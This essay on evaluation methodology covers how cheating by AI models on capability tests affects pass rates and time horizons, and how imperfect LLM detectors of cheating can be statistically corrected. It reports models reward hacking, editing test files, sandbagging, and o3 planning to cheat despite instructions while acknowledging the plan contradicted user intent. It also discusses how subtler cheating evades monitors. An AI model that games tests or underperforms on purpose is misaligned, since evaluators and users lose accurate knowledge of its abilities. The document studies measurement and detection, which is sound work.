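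If the model passes 17 of the 4-hour runs, the odds of passing at that length are 5.7 to 1. They fall by a factor of only 1.6 for each quadrupling in task length and don't become even until 724 hours. With 18 passes, the pass rates at 1 and 4 hours are equal, so the curve is flat and the horizon is infinite. With 13 passes, the horizon drops only to 6.9 hours. METR's interval is similarly lopsided, extending much further above 71 hours than below it.

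If the 16-hour runs count as failures, the same changes barely move the horizon, because 20 failures force the curve below 50% somewhere between 4 and 16 hours. The estimate is precise because the evaluator scored those 20 runs as failures, whether or not the model could have solved the tasks. Similarly, METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts for chance in the selection of tasks and runs, but not for the possibility that failure is the wrong label for runs in which the model cheated.

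The 86-hour estimate is also less stable than it looks. Two more passes on 16-hour tasks would raise it to about 2,000 hours, because the curve would then be almost flat and would cross 50% far beyond the length of the longest task.

### What does each rule estimate?

If the model cheated in the 15 runs with missing outcomes in the 100-run example, the pass rate is 60% when those runs count as failures, 70.6% when the evaluator discards them, and 75% when they count as successes.

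Counting runs with cheating as **failures** measures how often the model solves the task honestly in this test. This is a reasonable figure for a customer who can't use results obtained by cheating. It understates honest ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

Counting these runs as **successes** measures the score the model can get by any means. That can be useful to know, because getting around a test takes skill, and a model that does so might also get around controls elsewhere. But the score depends on the flaws in a particular test, so it may drop sharply once the evaluators fix them, even though the model hasn't changed.

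**Discarding** runs in which the model cheated gives an estimate of honest ability, but only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task. Evaluators can relax this assumption slightly by comparing tasks of the same length, as METR's curve does. But if the model cheats in every run at the longest tasks, no honest runs remain at those lengths, so positivity fails and the curve has to extrapolate. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability would support discarding, since a run aimed at fooling the grader isn't an attempt at the task. Their warning about narrow ranges of attempts fully applies to the runs that remain.

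For an ordinary pass rate, the failure and success rules give worst-case bounds on honest ability, provided the evaluators have found all the cheating. The two rules may not bound a time horizon, because a failure on a short task can push the horizon up, as it did for Opus 4.6. The highest possible horizon might come from counting cheating as failure on short tasks and as success on long ones. The range from 11.3 to 270 hours, which comes from applying each rule to all tasks, may therefore leave out some values compatible with the runs.

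### How clinical trials handle the same problem

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients in a drug trial take another drug. In a diabetes trial, doctors may give rescue medication to a patient whose blood sugar gets too high. The patient's final reading may then be good, but it doesn't show what the trial drug did.

The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators and manufacturers, addressed such cases in a 2019 guideline called ICH E9(R1). Under the guideline, researchers should define the *estimand*, the quantity a trial is meant to estimate, before they choose a method of analysis. They have to specify the treatment, the patients, the outcome, the summary statistic and how they will handle *intercurrent events*. These are events after the start of treatment, such as the use of rescue medication, that affect what an outcome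 means or whether it exists.

Three of the guideline's five strategies carry over easily to cheating:

| Strategy | In the diabetes trial | In a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final reading, with or without rescue medication | Keep the grader's verdict, with or without cheating |
| Composite | Count rescue medication as treatment failure | Count cheating as failure |
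| Hypothetical | Estimate the reading if rescue medication had not been available | Estimate the result if cheating had not been possible |

The table omits discarding because it lists estimands, the quantities to be estimated, and discarding is a method of analysis. Someone who discards cheating runs usually wants to estimate the hypothetical result, which can also be estimated in other ways, such as fixing the test and running it again. The framework is helpful mainly because it separates the choice of what to estimate from the choice of how to estimate it. An evaluator who states only that "cheating runs were excluded" has given the method but not the estimand.

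Choosing the rule in advance also prevents an evaluator from picking the one that gives the most convenient number. METR already had a standard rule when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and it published the alternatives next to the result. But METR had no honest runs on several long tasks, so it could not have measured what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on them without cheating, whatever rule it chose in advance.

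### How often do models cheat?

When cheating is rare, the rule for counting cheating runs hardly affects the score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old transcripts for cheating in 2025. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, use a broader definition than METR's: a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works, even if no instruction forbids it. They distinguish finding information that reveals the solution from satisfying an automatic grader without doing the task.

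| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of all runs solved this way | Where CAISI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 security tasks) | Found published solutions online | 0.3% | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% | o3 twice |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real repair | 0.2% | o4-mini on five tasks |
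| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 security tasks) | Produced the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

The percentages are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models scored each transcript and people confirmed the successful cases. The pooled percentages also hide differences between models. CAISI had one run per task from each of five models on SWE-bench Verified, so the five cases from o4-mini are 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's own. On CVE-Bench, counting cheating as failure instead of success would lower the overall pass rate by at least 4.8 percentage points.

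CAISI also found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, all 14 models it examined tried at least once to guess the answer from clues in the task, and some did so in most of their runs, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the test files, which had no effect because the scoring system restores them before grading.

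A failed attempt to cheat scores zero whether an evaluator counts cheating as failure or counts it as success by keeping the grader's verdict. But if the evaluator discards cheating runs, the result can depend heavily on whether failed attempts are discarded too. In the time-horizon example, discarding all 20 of the 16-hour runs gives a horizon of 16 hours. Discarding only the 14 that fooled the grader, and keeping the other six as failures, gives about 6 hours. The second method is hard to defend because it discards runs for scoring well while keeping similar runs that scored badly. But on Cybench, discarding every run that contains a guess would remove most of the data for some models. An evaluator who plans to discard cheating runs therefore has to say whether a run with one failed guess and hours of honest work counts as cheating.

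METR had seen much higher rates in particular settings. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, or at least 30% of runs, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. People offered cash for high scores on the same tasks almost never cheated in comparable ways, and METR knew of only one case.

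Cheating rates still vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan tested recent models on 25 scenarios in December 2026, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If rates differ that much on a capability benchmark, which of two models ranks higher can depend on the rule for counting runs with cheating.

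### Because they can't, or because it's cheaper?

The right correction depends largely on why the model cheats. If it cheats only on tasks it can't solve, the 15 cheating runs in the 100-run example would all have failed otherwise, and its success rate without cheating is 60%. If it cheats whenever it comes across a shortcut, however hard the task, those runs would have succeeded about as often as the others, and 70.6% is about right. If it mostly uses shortcuts to save effort on tasks it could have solved, the rate is closer to 75%.

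Some evidence suggests that models cheat because they can't solve the task. RE-Bench tasks are harder than most HCAST tasks, and METR lists this as one possible reason for o3's behaviour on RE-Bench. METR also notes that the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass, and that the two sets of tasks used different agent programs. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated most of the time. This shows that models will cheat when there is no honest solution, but the experiment didn't test what they do when there is one.

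The same experiment found that more capable models generally cheated more. No model could solve the impossible tasks honestly, so the difference must come from the stronger models being better at finding shortcuts or more inclined to use them. CAISI's results also suggest that the opportunity to cheat matters, because several models exploited the same loopholes on the same CVE-Bench tasks. But the models may have cheated on those tasks because they were too hard for any of them to solve honestly.

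Misunderstanding the rules seems a poor explanation for cheating, at least by o3. METR took a task on which o3 often cheated and added instructions to solve it as intended, or not to cheat. In 20 runs with each wording, the instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR asked o3 about one such plan ten times, it answered each time that the plan did not follow the user's intention. These results are consistent with both of the other explanations, that the model has no honest solution or that the shortcut takes less work.

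Task length can't distinguish the two explanations either, because both predict more cheating on longer tasks. A task that takes a human 16 hours is harder to solve than a 1-hour task, and solving it honestly also takes more effort.

Four kinds of evidence would be more informative:

- *Honest runs on the same task.* METR makes six runs per task. If a model cheats in three and solves the task honestly in the other three, it probably didn't cheat because the task was beyond it. This comparison is impossible for tasks on which every run involved cheating.
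- *When the cheating starts.* A shortcut after hours of failed work suggests inability, while a shortcut in the first few steps suggests convenience. It is only a suggestion, because a model might recognise at once that a task is too hard.
- *Planted loopholes.* Evaluators could add the same loophole to a random half of the runs at tasks that the model reliably solves. Cheating there can't be due to inability.
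- *A repaired test.* Evaluators could close the loopholes and rerun the tasks on which the model cheated.

The repaired test is the most useful, because it shows directly whether the model solves the tasks without the loophole, and nobody has to decide why it cheated. If the model solves 1 of the 15 tasks after the repair, its honest pass rate is 61%, close to the figure for counting cheating as failure. If it solves 11, the rate is 71%, close to the figure for discarding those runs. The repair must not make the tasks easier or harder, and reviewers have to read the new transcripts because the model may find another loophole.

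### Reaching a judgement without a number

In assessing whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable, METR concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

METR based this judgement on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Such a judgement can be less precise than a time horizon, so METR didn't have to decide between 11 and 71 hours if the other evidence made it unlikely that the model was far ahead of its rivals.

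The trend is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. It gives good reason to expect a new model to be somewhat better than the last one, but it is little help in judging whether this particular model is an exception, which is what a safety evaluation most needs to find out. The benchmark scores could reveal an exception, but they came from the developer, and METR's post doesn't give them or explain how OpenAI counted cheating in those tests.

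OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post, because METR had seen confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

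## Can a detector's errors be corrected after the measurement?

The rules for counting cheating runs all assume that the evaluator knows which runs involved cheating. On a large test nobody reads every transcript, so the evaluator relies on a detector, usually a language model, that misses some cheating and flags some honest work. If the evaluator knows how often the detector makes each error, they can use simple algebra to correct the share of flagged runs and better estimate how often the tested model cheated.

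### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let θ be the true share of runs with cheating and p the share that the detector flags. The detector's sensitivity is q₁ and its specificity is q₀. It flags a share q₁ of the cheating runs and, by mistake, a share 1 − q₀ of the honest ones, so

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of a screening test that makes errors. It also applies to refusals, wrong answers or anything else a detector labels yes or no.

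Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 1,200 of 10,000 runs, or 12%. The corrected share is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 8.75%, or 875 runs. The detector would catch about 744 of those and wrongly flag about 456 of the 9,125 honest runs. So 38% of its flags are false alarms, even though it clears 95% of honest runs.

If the detector flags only 4% of runs, the formula gives −1.25%. A share can't be negative, so evaluators usually report zero. This is sensible only when the number of runs is small. In 200 honest runs we would expect 10 false alarms, and 8 could easily be chance. In 10,000 honest runs we would expect 500, and 400 is far too few to be chance. The specificity on these runs must then be higher than 0.95, and the evaluator should measure it again before reporting anything.

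A corrected estimate of zero also means little if the detector is weak. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checks the work of transaction agents. On one batch the checker flagged nothing, so the correction gives zero or less, yet human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The paper also estimates that if the checker flagged 10% of turns in a conversation, the true share could be about 50%, because its sensitivity is only about 0.2. It calls this an order-of-magnitude illustration because the formula needs both figures at the same level, but the sensitivity was measured over patterns of defects and the flagged share over single turns. An evaluator would make the same mistake by measuring a detector on short extracts and applying the result to whole runs.

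### How uncertain is the corrected share?

Statisticians call the denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags cheating and honest runs equally often. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the flagged share by 1/J, which is 1.25 in the example and 5 for a detector that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of run.

Evaluators also have to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration sample, a set of transcripts with trusted labels, and those estimates have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share as approximately

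[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²,

where n is the number of runs under test, m₁ the number of cheating runs in the calibration sample and m₀ the number of honest ones.

With 1,000 runs under test, a flagged share of 12% has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. Dividing by J raises it to 1.3. If the calibration sample has 100 runs of each kind, the uncertainty from calibration raises it to 2.8, and the 95% interval around 8.75% runs from about 3% to 14%. Testing more runs barely helps, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 2.5 points.

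More than three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because nearly all the runs are honest and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Labelling 1,000 honest calibration runs instead of 100 would cut the standard error to 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and then dividing the remaining labels unevenly. For 200 labels in this example, their rule assigns about 162 to honest runs and 38 to cheating ones, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points.

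In simulations with 1,000 test items, 200 calibration items, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time at every true share. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true shares where the two kinds of error canceled out.

Very small calibration samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimates how often language models recommend items that exist in a given catalogue. For MovieLens, a film catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

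### Combining hand labels with the detector's

An evaluator who can label 200 randomly chosen runs could ignore the detector and report the share of those runs that contain cheating. If the true share is 8.75%, this estimate has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same 200 labels plus the detector's results on 1,000 unlabeled runs, has a standard error of 2.4 points, so adding the detector makes the estimate less precise.

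The problem extends beyond this example. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge equally accurate on both kinds of item, correction can beat hand labels alone only if the judge's accuracy exceeds about 85%, even with unlimited test items. At 90% accuracy, the true share also has to lie between 17% and 83%, which rules out rare behaviour. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, met the condition.

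Other methods make better use of the hand labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the flagged share and subtracts the detector's average error in the calibration sample:

θ = (flagged share under test) − (flagged share − true share, in the calibration sample).

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the hand-labelled share and uses the detector only to adjust it:

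θ = (true share in the calibration sample) + λ × (flagged share under test − flagged share in the calibration sample).

The factor λ depends on how closely the detector's labels follow the true ones. With n runs under test and m calibration runs, the best λ is n/(n + m) times the covariance between the detector's labels and the true ones, divided by the variance of the detector's labels. If the detector is uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the hand labels.

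The efficient-influence-function (EIF) estimator comes from a theory of how precise any estimate can be with given data. Let μ(1) be the share of flagged runs that really contain cheating, and μ(0) the share of unflagged runs that do. Then

θ = (average of μ over all runs) + (average of true label − μ over the calibration runs).

With yes/no labels, if the evaluator takes the two values of μ directly from the calibration sample, the second average is exactly zero. The method then counts each flagged run as μ(1) of a cheating run and each unflagged run as μ(0) of one.

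Suppose the random sample of 200 contains 16 cheating runs, and the detector flags 14 of these and 8 of the 184 honest ones. It flags 11% of the sample and 12% of the other 1,000 runs. The standard errors below assume a true share of 8.75% and the detector from the earlier example.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 16/200 | 8.0% | 2.0 points |
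| Rogan–Gladen | (0.1200 − 0.0435) / (0.8750 − 0.0435) | 9.2% | 2.4 points |
| PPI | 12% − (11% − 8%) | 9.0% | 2.0 points |
| PPI++ | 8% + 0.52 × (12% − 11%) | 8.5% | 1.5 points |
| EIF | (142 × 0.636 + 1,058 × 0.011) / 1,200 | 8.5% | 1.5 points |

To match PPI++ with hand labels alone, the evaluator would have to read about 335 transcripts instead of 200.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the last two rows agree. It proves that for yes/no labels in large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as the EIF estimator, and no estimator can be more precise without further assumptions. It also proves that PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the detector is perfect.

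The simulations used 2,000 items, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had true labels, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. The 90% intervals from every correction contained the true value about 90% of the time or more. The intervals from PPI++ and EIF were typically 35–55% narrower than those from PPI. With the weakest judge, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and EIF.

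The differences were also large on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Chen, Lu and colleagues took three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with other models, used a random 10% of the votes as the calibration sample, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the answers. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27–0.30 wide with PPI++ and EIF, 0.35–0.44 with PPI, and 0.76–0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. Since a win rate must be between 0 and 1, the Rogan–Gladen intervals are nearly worthless. But the judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and even the best methods seem to have gained little from them. The 41 to 49 votes in each calibration sample would alone give an interval 0.23–0.26 wide by the usual binomial formula.

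### When the calibration runs come from somewhere else

PPI++ looks better so far, but it needs calibration runs drawn from the runs under test, either at random or with known probabilities so that the evaluator can weight them. Rogan–Gladen only needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration runs and the runs under test, so the calibration sample can contain any proportion of cheating. This helps because cheating is rare, but people who build calibration sets tend to collect many examples of it.

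In the calibration sample, the detector flags 85 of 100 cheating runs and 5 of 100 honest runs. If it flags 12% of the runs under test, Rogan–Gladen correctly estimates that 8.75% contain cheating. PPI gives 17%, because it adds the 5-point difference between the 100 calibration runs that contained cheating and the 90 that were flagged, out of 200. Applying this sample's μ(1) and μ(0) to the runs under test gives 23%.

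In simulations where the true share differed between calibration and test data, Lee and colleagues also found that only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports similar evidence, even though it proposes a rival method based on continuous judge scores. When the paper varied the share of positive cases in the calibration data from 30% to 70%, with about 51% in the test data, its own method was wrong by up to 14 percentage points in either direction. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points, although the paper's method was more precise when the two sets matched.

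An evaluator who can label a random sample of the current runs should therefore use PPI++ or EIF. Rogan–Gladen is for one who has only an older or deliberately enriched calibration set, and it depends on the detector's error rates being the same on the new runs.

A detector's error rates may change when it is applied to a new model, and a correction that uses the old rates will then be wrong. Suppose the detector flags 12% of transcripts, and the evaluator assumes a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected estimate is 8.75%. If the new model cheats more subtly and the sensitivity falls to 0.60, the true share is 0.07/0.55, or 12.7%. If instead the new model writes unusual but honest code and the specificity falls to 0.90, the true share is only 2.7%. Near the original values, one point of specificity changes the estimate by about 1.1 points, while one point of sensitivity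 changes it by about 0.1.

A larger calibration set doesn't remove this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction with 48 labelled answers per experimental condition and got an interval that included zero. It notes that more labels would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have depended on the assumption that error rates in the 288 audited answers also hold for the 300 answers to be scored.

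All of these methods also treat the calibration labels as correct, but the detector's output can bias them. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which, according to the paper, pulls their answers towards it. A detector that influences its own calibration labels will seem more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.

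### One calibration set for several models

Reusing one calibration set for every model saves a lot of labelling, and it is tempting because Rogan–Gladen seems to allow it. If two models share the same q₁ and q₀, the estimated difference between them is simply

(p for model A − p for model B) / J.

Any difference in the detector's error rates on the two models then looks like a real difference between them, and dividing by J magnifies it. Suppose both models cheat in 8.75% of runs, but the detector's sensitivity is 0.85 for one and 0.60 for the other. It flags 12% of the first model's runs and 9.8% of the second's. Correcting both rates with the first model's calibration gives 8.75% and 6.0%, so the second model appears to cheat less because the detector misses more of its cheating.

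*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong on real data. It compares the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the mathematics and biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

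| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

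In biology, Gemma is the better model, but shared calibration puts it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The corrected estimate is less accurate than the raw scores. Separate calibration avoids this false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval becomes more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly puts Gemma ahead but overestimates its lead, and the interval narrowly excludes the true value.

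The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so a check of the calibration data would have clearly shown the problem. The mathematics result is more worrying because the error rates looked compatible. The two values of J were 0.52 and 0.40, and the interval for their difference included zero. Yet the shared calibration still put Qwen ahead with high confidence when the two models were actually tied.

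Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the models' values, with intervals. Sharing calibration data requires at least that the interval for the difference include zero, but this doesn't prove that sharing is safe. The check also needs labelled runs from every model, so sharing saves much less labelling.

PPI++ does not avoid this problem. If the calibration data came from model C and the judge has the same error rates on both models, then p for A minus p for C equals J times the true difference. Recovering the true difference requires setting λ to 1/J, which makes PPI++ equivalent to Rogan–Gladen.

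### Limiting how bad the detector can be

With few labels, the estimates of q₁ and q₀ can be implausible and make the corrected share implausible too. To avoid this, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use constrained maximum likelihood in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They choose the true share, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make all the labels most probable, but consider only error rates within a set plausible range.

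The bounds on the detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate come from the calibration sample. If the detector caught 14 of 16 cheating runs and flagged 8 of 184 honest ones, the method's default 75% intervals would run from about 73% to 93% for sensitivity and from about 3% to 7% for the false-alarm rate. Labeling more runs narrows the intervals.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chatbot. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and EIF. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates for each group lowered it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. Because these figures are for squared error, the typical error fell by at most about 5% and 16%, which is useful but not enough to make up for a weak detector.

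The bounds can also bias the estimate if they exclude the true error rates, and labelling more runs under the same bounds won't fix this. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, a wrong false-alarm rate causes most of this bias, so an evaluator looking for rare cheating should set that bound most carefully. They also use the same labels to set the bounds and fit the model. This worked in their experiments, but their theory doesn't cover it.

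### How good are real detectors?

The detector in the running example is realistic. METR built a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) to find out how well language models spot behaviour that could spoil an evaluation. It has 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the runs and found that 1,014 were benign and the other 1,676 contained at least one such behaviour.

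The reviewed runs include 103 natural examples of the kind of cheating METR looks for, which it calls reward hacking. Natural sandbagging was much harder to find, so METR generated 1,505 runs by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, refuse selectively or reason about whether to do so. Another model then edited the reasoning to remove any mention of the instructions.

METR's detectors read each transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated for context, and give a score from 0 to 10. METR could afford to review false alarms in about 5% of runs, so it reports the detection rates at that level:

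| Behaviour | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Sandbagging | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Correcting with the error rates in the first row lowers a flagged share of 12% to 8.5%. For 1,000 new runs, the standard error of the corrected share would be about 1.5 percentage points if those rates were estimated from the 103 hacking and 1,014 benign runs and carried over perfectly.

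There are good reasons to doubt that these rates carry over. METR found the natural examples through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classifiers, which are more likely to turn up blatant cheating than subtle cheating. More than 40 of the examples come from one model, o3. METR also compared hacking runs only with entirely benign ones. When it included runs with other labels, such as giving up early, the detectors performed worse and raised more false alarms. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the detectors missed a few obvious cases that METR found by other means. The 0.78 rate for sandbagging comes from underperformance that was instructed and often obvious, and METR warns that real sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript.

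METR says that the frequencies in MALT don't show how often models misbehave, because of how it selected the runs. Calibrating a detector on MALT therefore requires Rogan–Gladen, since PPI++ relies on those frequencies being representative.

METR presumes that the other 8,229 runs are benign, but nobody has reviewed them. It estimates that 6% of their labels are wrong, and it leaves these runs out of the detection rates. Suppose that an evaluator used them to measure specificity and that all the mislabelled runs really contained reward hacking. The detector would flag 87% of the mislabelled runs and 5% of the rest, or 9.9% in total. Its specificity would appear to be 0.90, because correct flags on mislabelled runs would count as false alarms. Correcting a flagged share of 12% would then give 2.7% instead of 8.5%.

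### From a cheating rate to a pass rate

Suppose the evaluator now has a sound estimate that 875 of 10,000 runs contain cheating, and the grader passed 6,000 of the 10,000. If cheating counts as failure, the pass rate could be anywhere from 51.25% to 60%, depending on how many of the 875 the grader passed, since the rest already count as failures.

The natural next step is to correct the passing and failing runs separately. Say the detector flagged 900 of the 6,000 passing runs and 300 of the 4,000 failing ones. The result depends on whether its error rates are the same in both groups:

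| Error rates | Cheating among passing runs | Cheating among failing runs | Pass rate, cheating as failure | Pass rate, cheating runs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.95 in both groups | 750 | 125 | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.90 and 0.92 for passing runs, 0.78 and 0.995 for failing runs | 512 | 361 | 54.9% | 60.1% |

The second row describes a detector that tends to mistake clever, successful solutions for cheating. Across all runs, its sensitivity is still 0.85 and its specificity 0.95, and the overall cheating rate matches the first row's to within rounding. A calibration sample that mixes passing and failing runs can't distinguish the two rows, so the evaluator has to measure the detector's error rates separately for each group. If cheating counts as failure, measuring them on the passing runs is enough. MALT's published detection rates don't help, because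 METR labels a run as reward hacking if the model attempted it, whether or not the attempt worked.

Even a perfect correction of the overall rate leaves the individual labels unchanged. Of the 1,200 flagged runs, about 456 are honest, and about 131 of the 8,800 runs that the detector cleared are cheating. The formula gives the number of mislabeled runs in each group but doesn't identify them. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only 4 points but still left 24 items with the wrong label.

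This matters for any result that depends on which runs contained cheating, such as METR's time horizon, where a few long tasks largely determine the estimate. An evaluator could treat every flagged run as having a 62% chance of being real cheating and weight the runs accordingly when fitting the curve. That would assume that a flag is as likely to be correct on a one-minute task as on a 16-hour one, and for the longest tasks it would be safer to have someone read the transcripts.

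## What if only flagged transcripts were checked, or no trusted labels exist?

The Rogan–Gladen correction and its alternatives need trusted labels for transcripts the detector flagged and for some it didn't. Evaluators often have labels only for the flagged transcripts, because reading takes time and those are the obvious ones to read.

Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts for cheating, and reviewers confirm 40 of them. If nobody reads the other 950, the detector's sensitivity will appear to be 100% however many cases it missed, because the only known cases are the 40 it caught.

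Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Doctors need biopsies to learn how well a blood test finds cancer, but few people with a normal blood test get one. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts

Suppose the reviewers also read a random 100 of the 950 unflagged transcripts and find cheating in 2. At that rate, the detector missed about 19 cases (2% of 950). The true share of cheating is then about 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%, and the detector's sensitivity is about 40/59, or 68%.

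Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the general version of this correction in 1983. If f is the share of transcripts that the detector flags, a the share of checked flagged transcripts that are true cases, and b the same share for checked unflagged ones, then

true share = f × a + (1 − f) × b

sensitivity = f × a / [f × a + (1 − f) × b].

In the example, that gives 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059 for the true share and 0.04/0.059 for the sensitivity.

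The correction assumes that the choice of which transcripts to check depends only on recorded features, here the flag. Reviewers break this assumption if they pick unflagged transcripts that look suspicious. Say 50 of the 950 unflagged transcripts have surprisingly high scores. The reviewers read 40 of these and find 8 cases, then read 60 of the other 900 and find 1. Pooling the two groups gives 9 cases in 100 and an estimate of about 86 missed cases. Estimating each group separately gives 10 missed cases among the high-scoring transcripts and 15 among the rest, or 25 in total. The separate estimate is possible only if someone recorded which transcripts had surprising scores.

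Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analyse an extreme case, a trial of three screening tests for prostate cancer, in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening*. Of the 403 men with complete results, 221 were negative on all three tests. Only one of those 221 had a biopsy, because a separate computer system had detected a lesion. If applied literally, the correction would assign his result to the other 220. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to check a random share of the negatives.

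### A handful of missed cases decides the answer

Even with a random sample, the corrected sensitivity depends on very few transcripts:

| True cases among the 100 unflagged transcripts read | Estimated missed cases | True share | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 5.0% | 81% |
| 2 | 19 | 5.9% | 68% |
| 3 | 28.5 | 6.9% | 58% |
| 5 | 47.5 | 8.8% | 46% |

Finding 2 cases in 100 gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 7.0% for the true rate, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 37% to 95%. The estimate of the true share is more precise, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The standard error would have been about 1.9 points if the reviewers had ignored the detector and read 150 transcripts at random, so the detector is useful even though its sensitivity is poorly known.

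*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the test missed no cases among the women checked. One missed case would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

They also simulated screening 5,000 patients, of whom about 10% had the definitive test, mostly those with high screening scores. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one. Its true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86.

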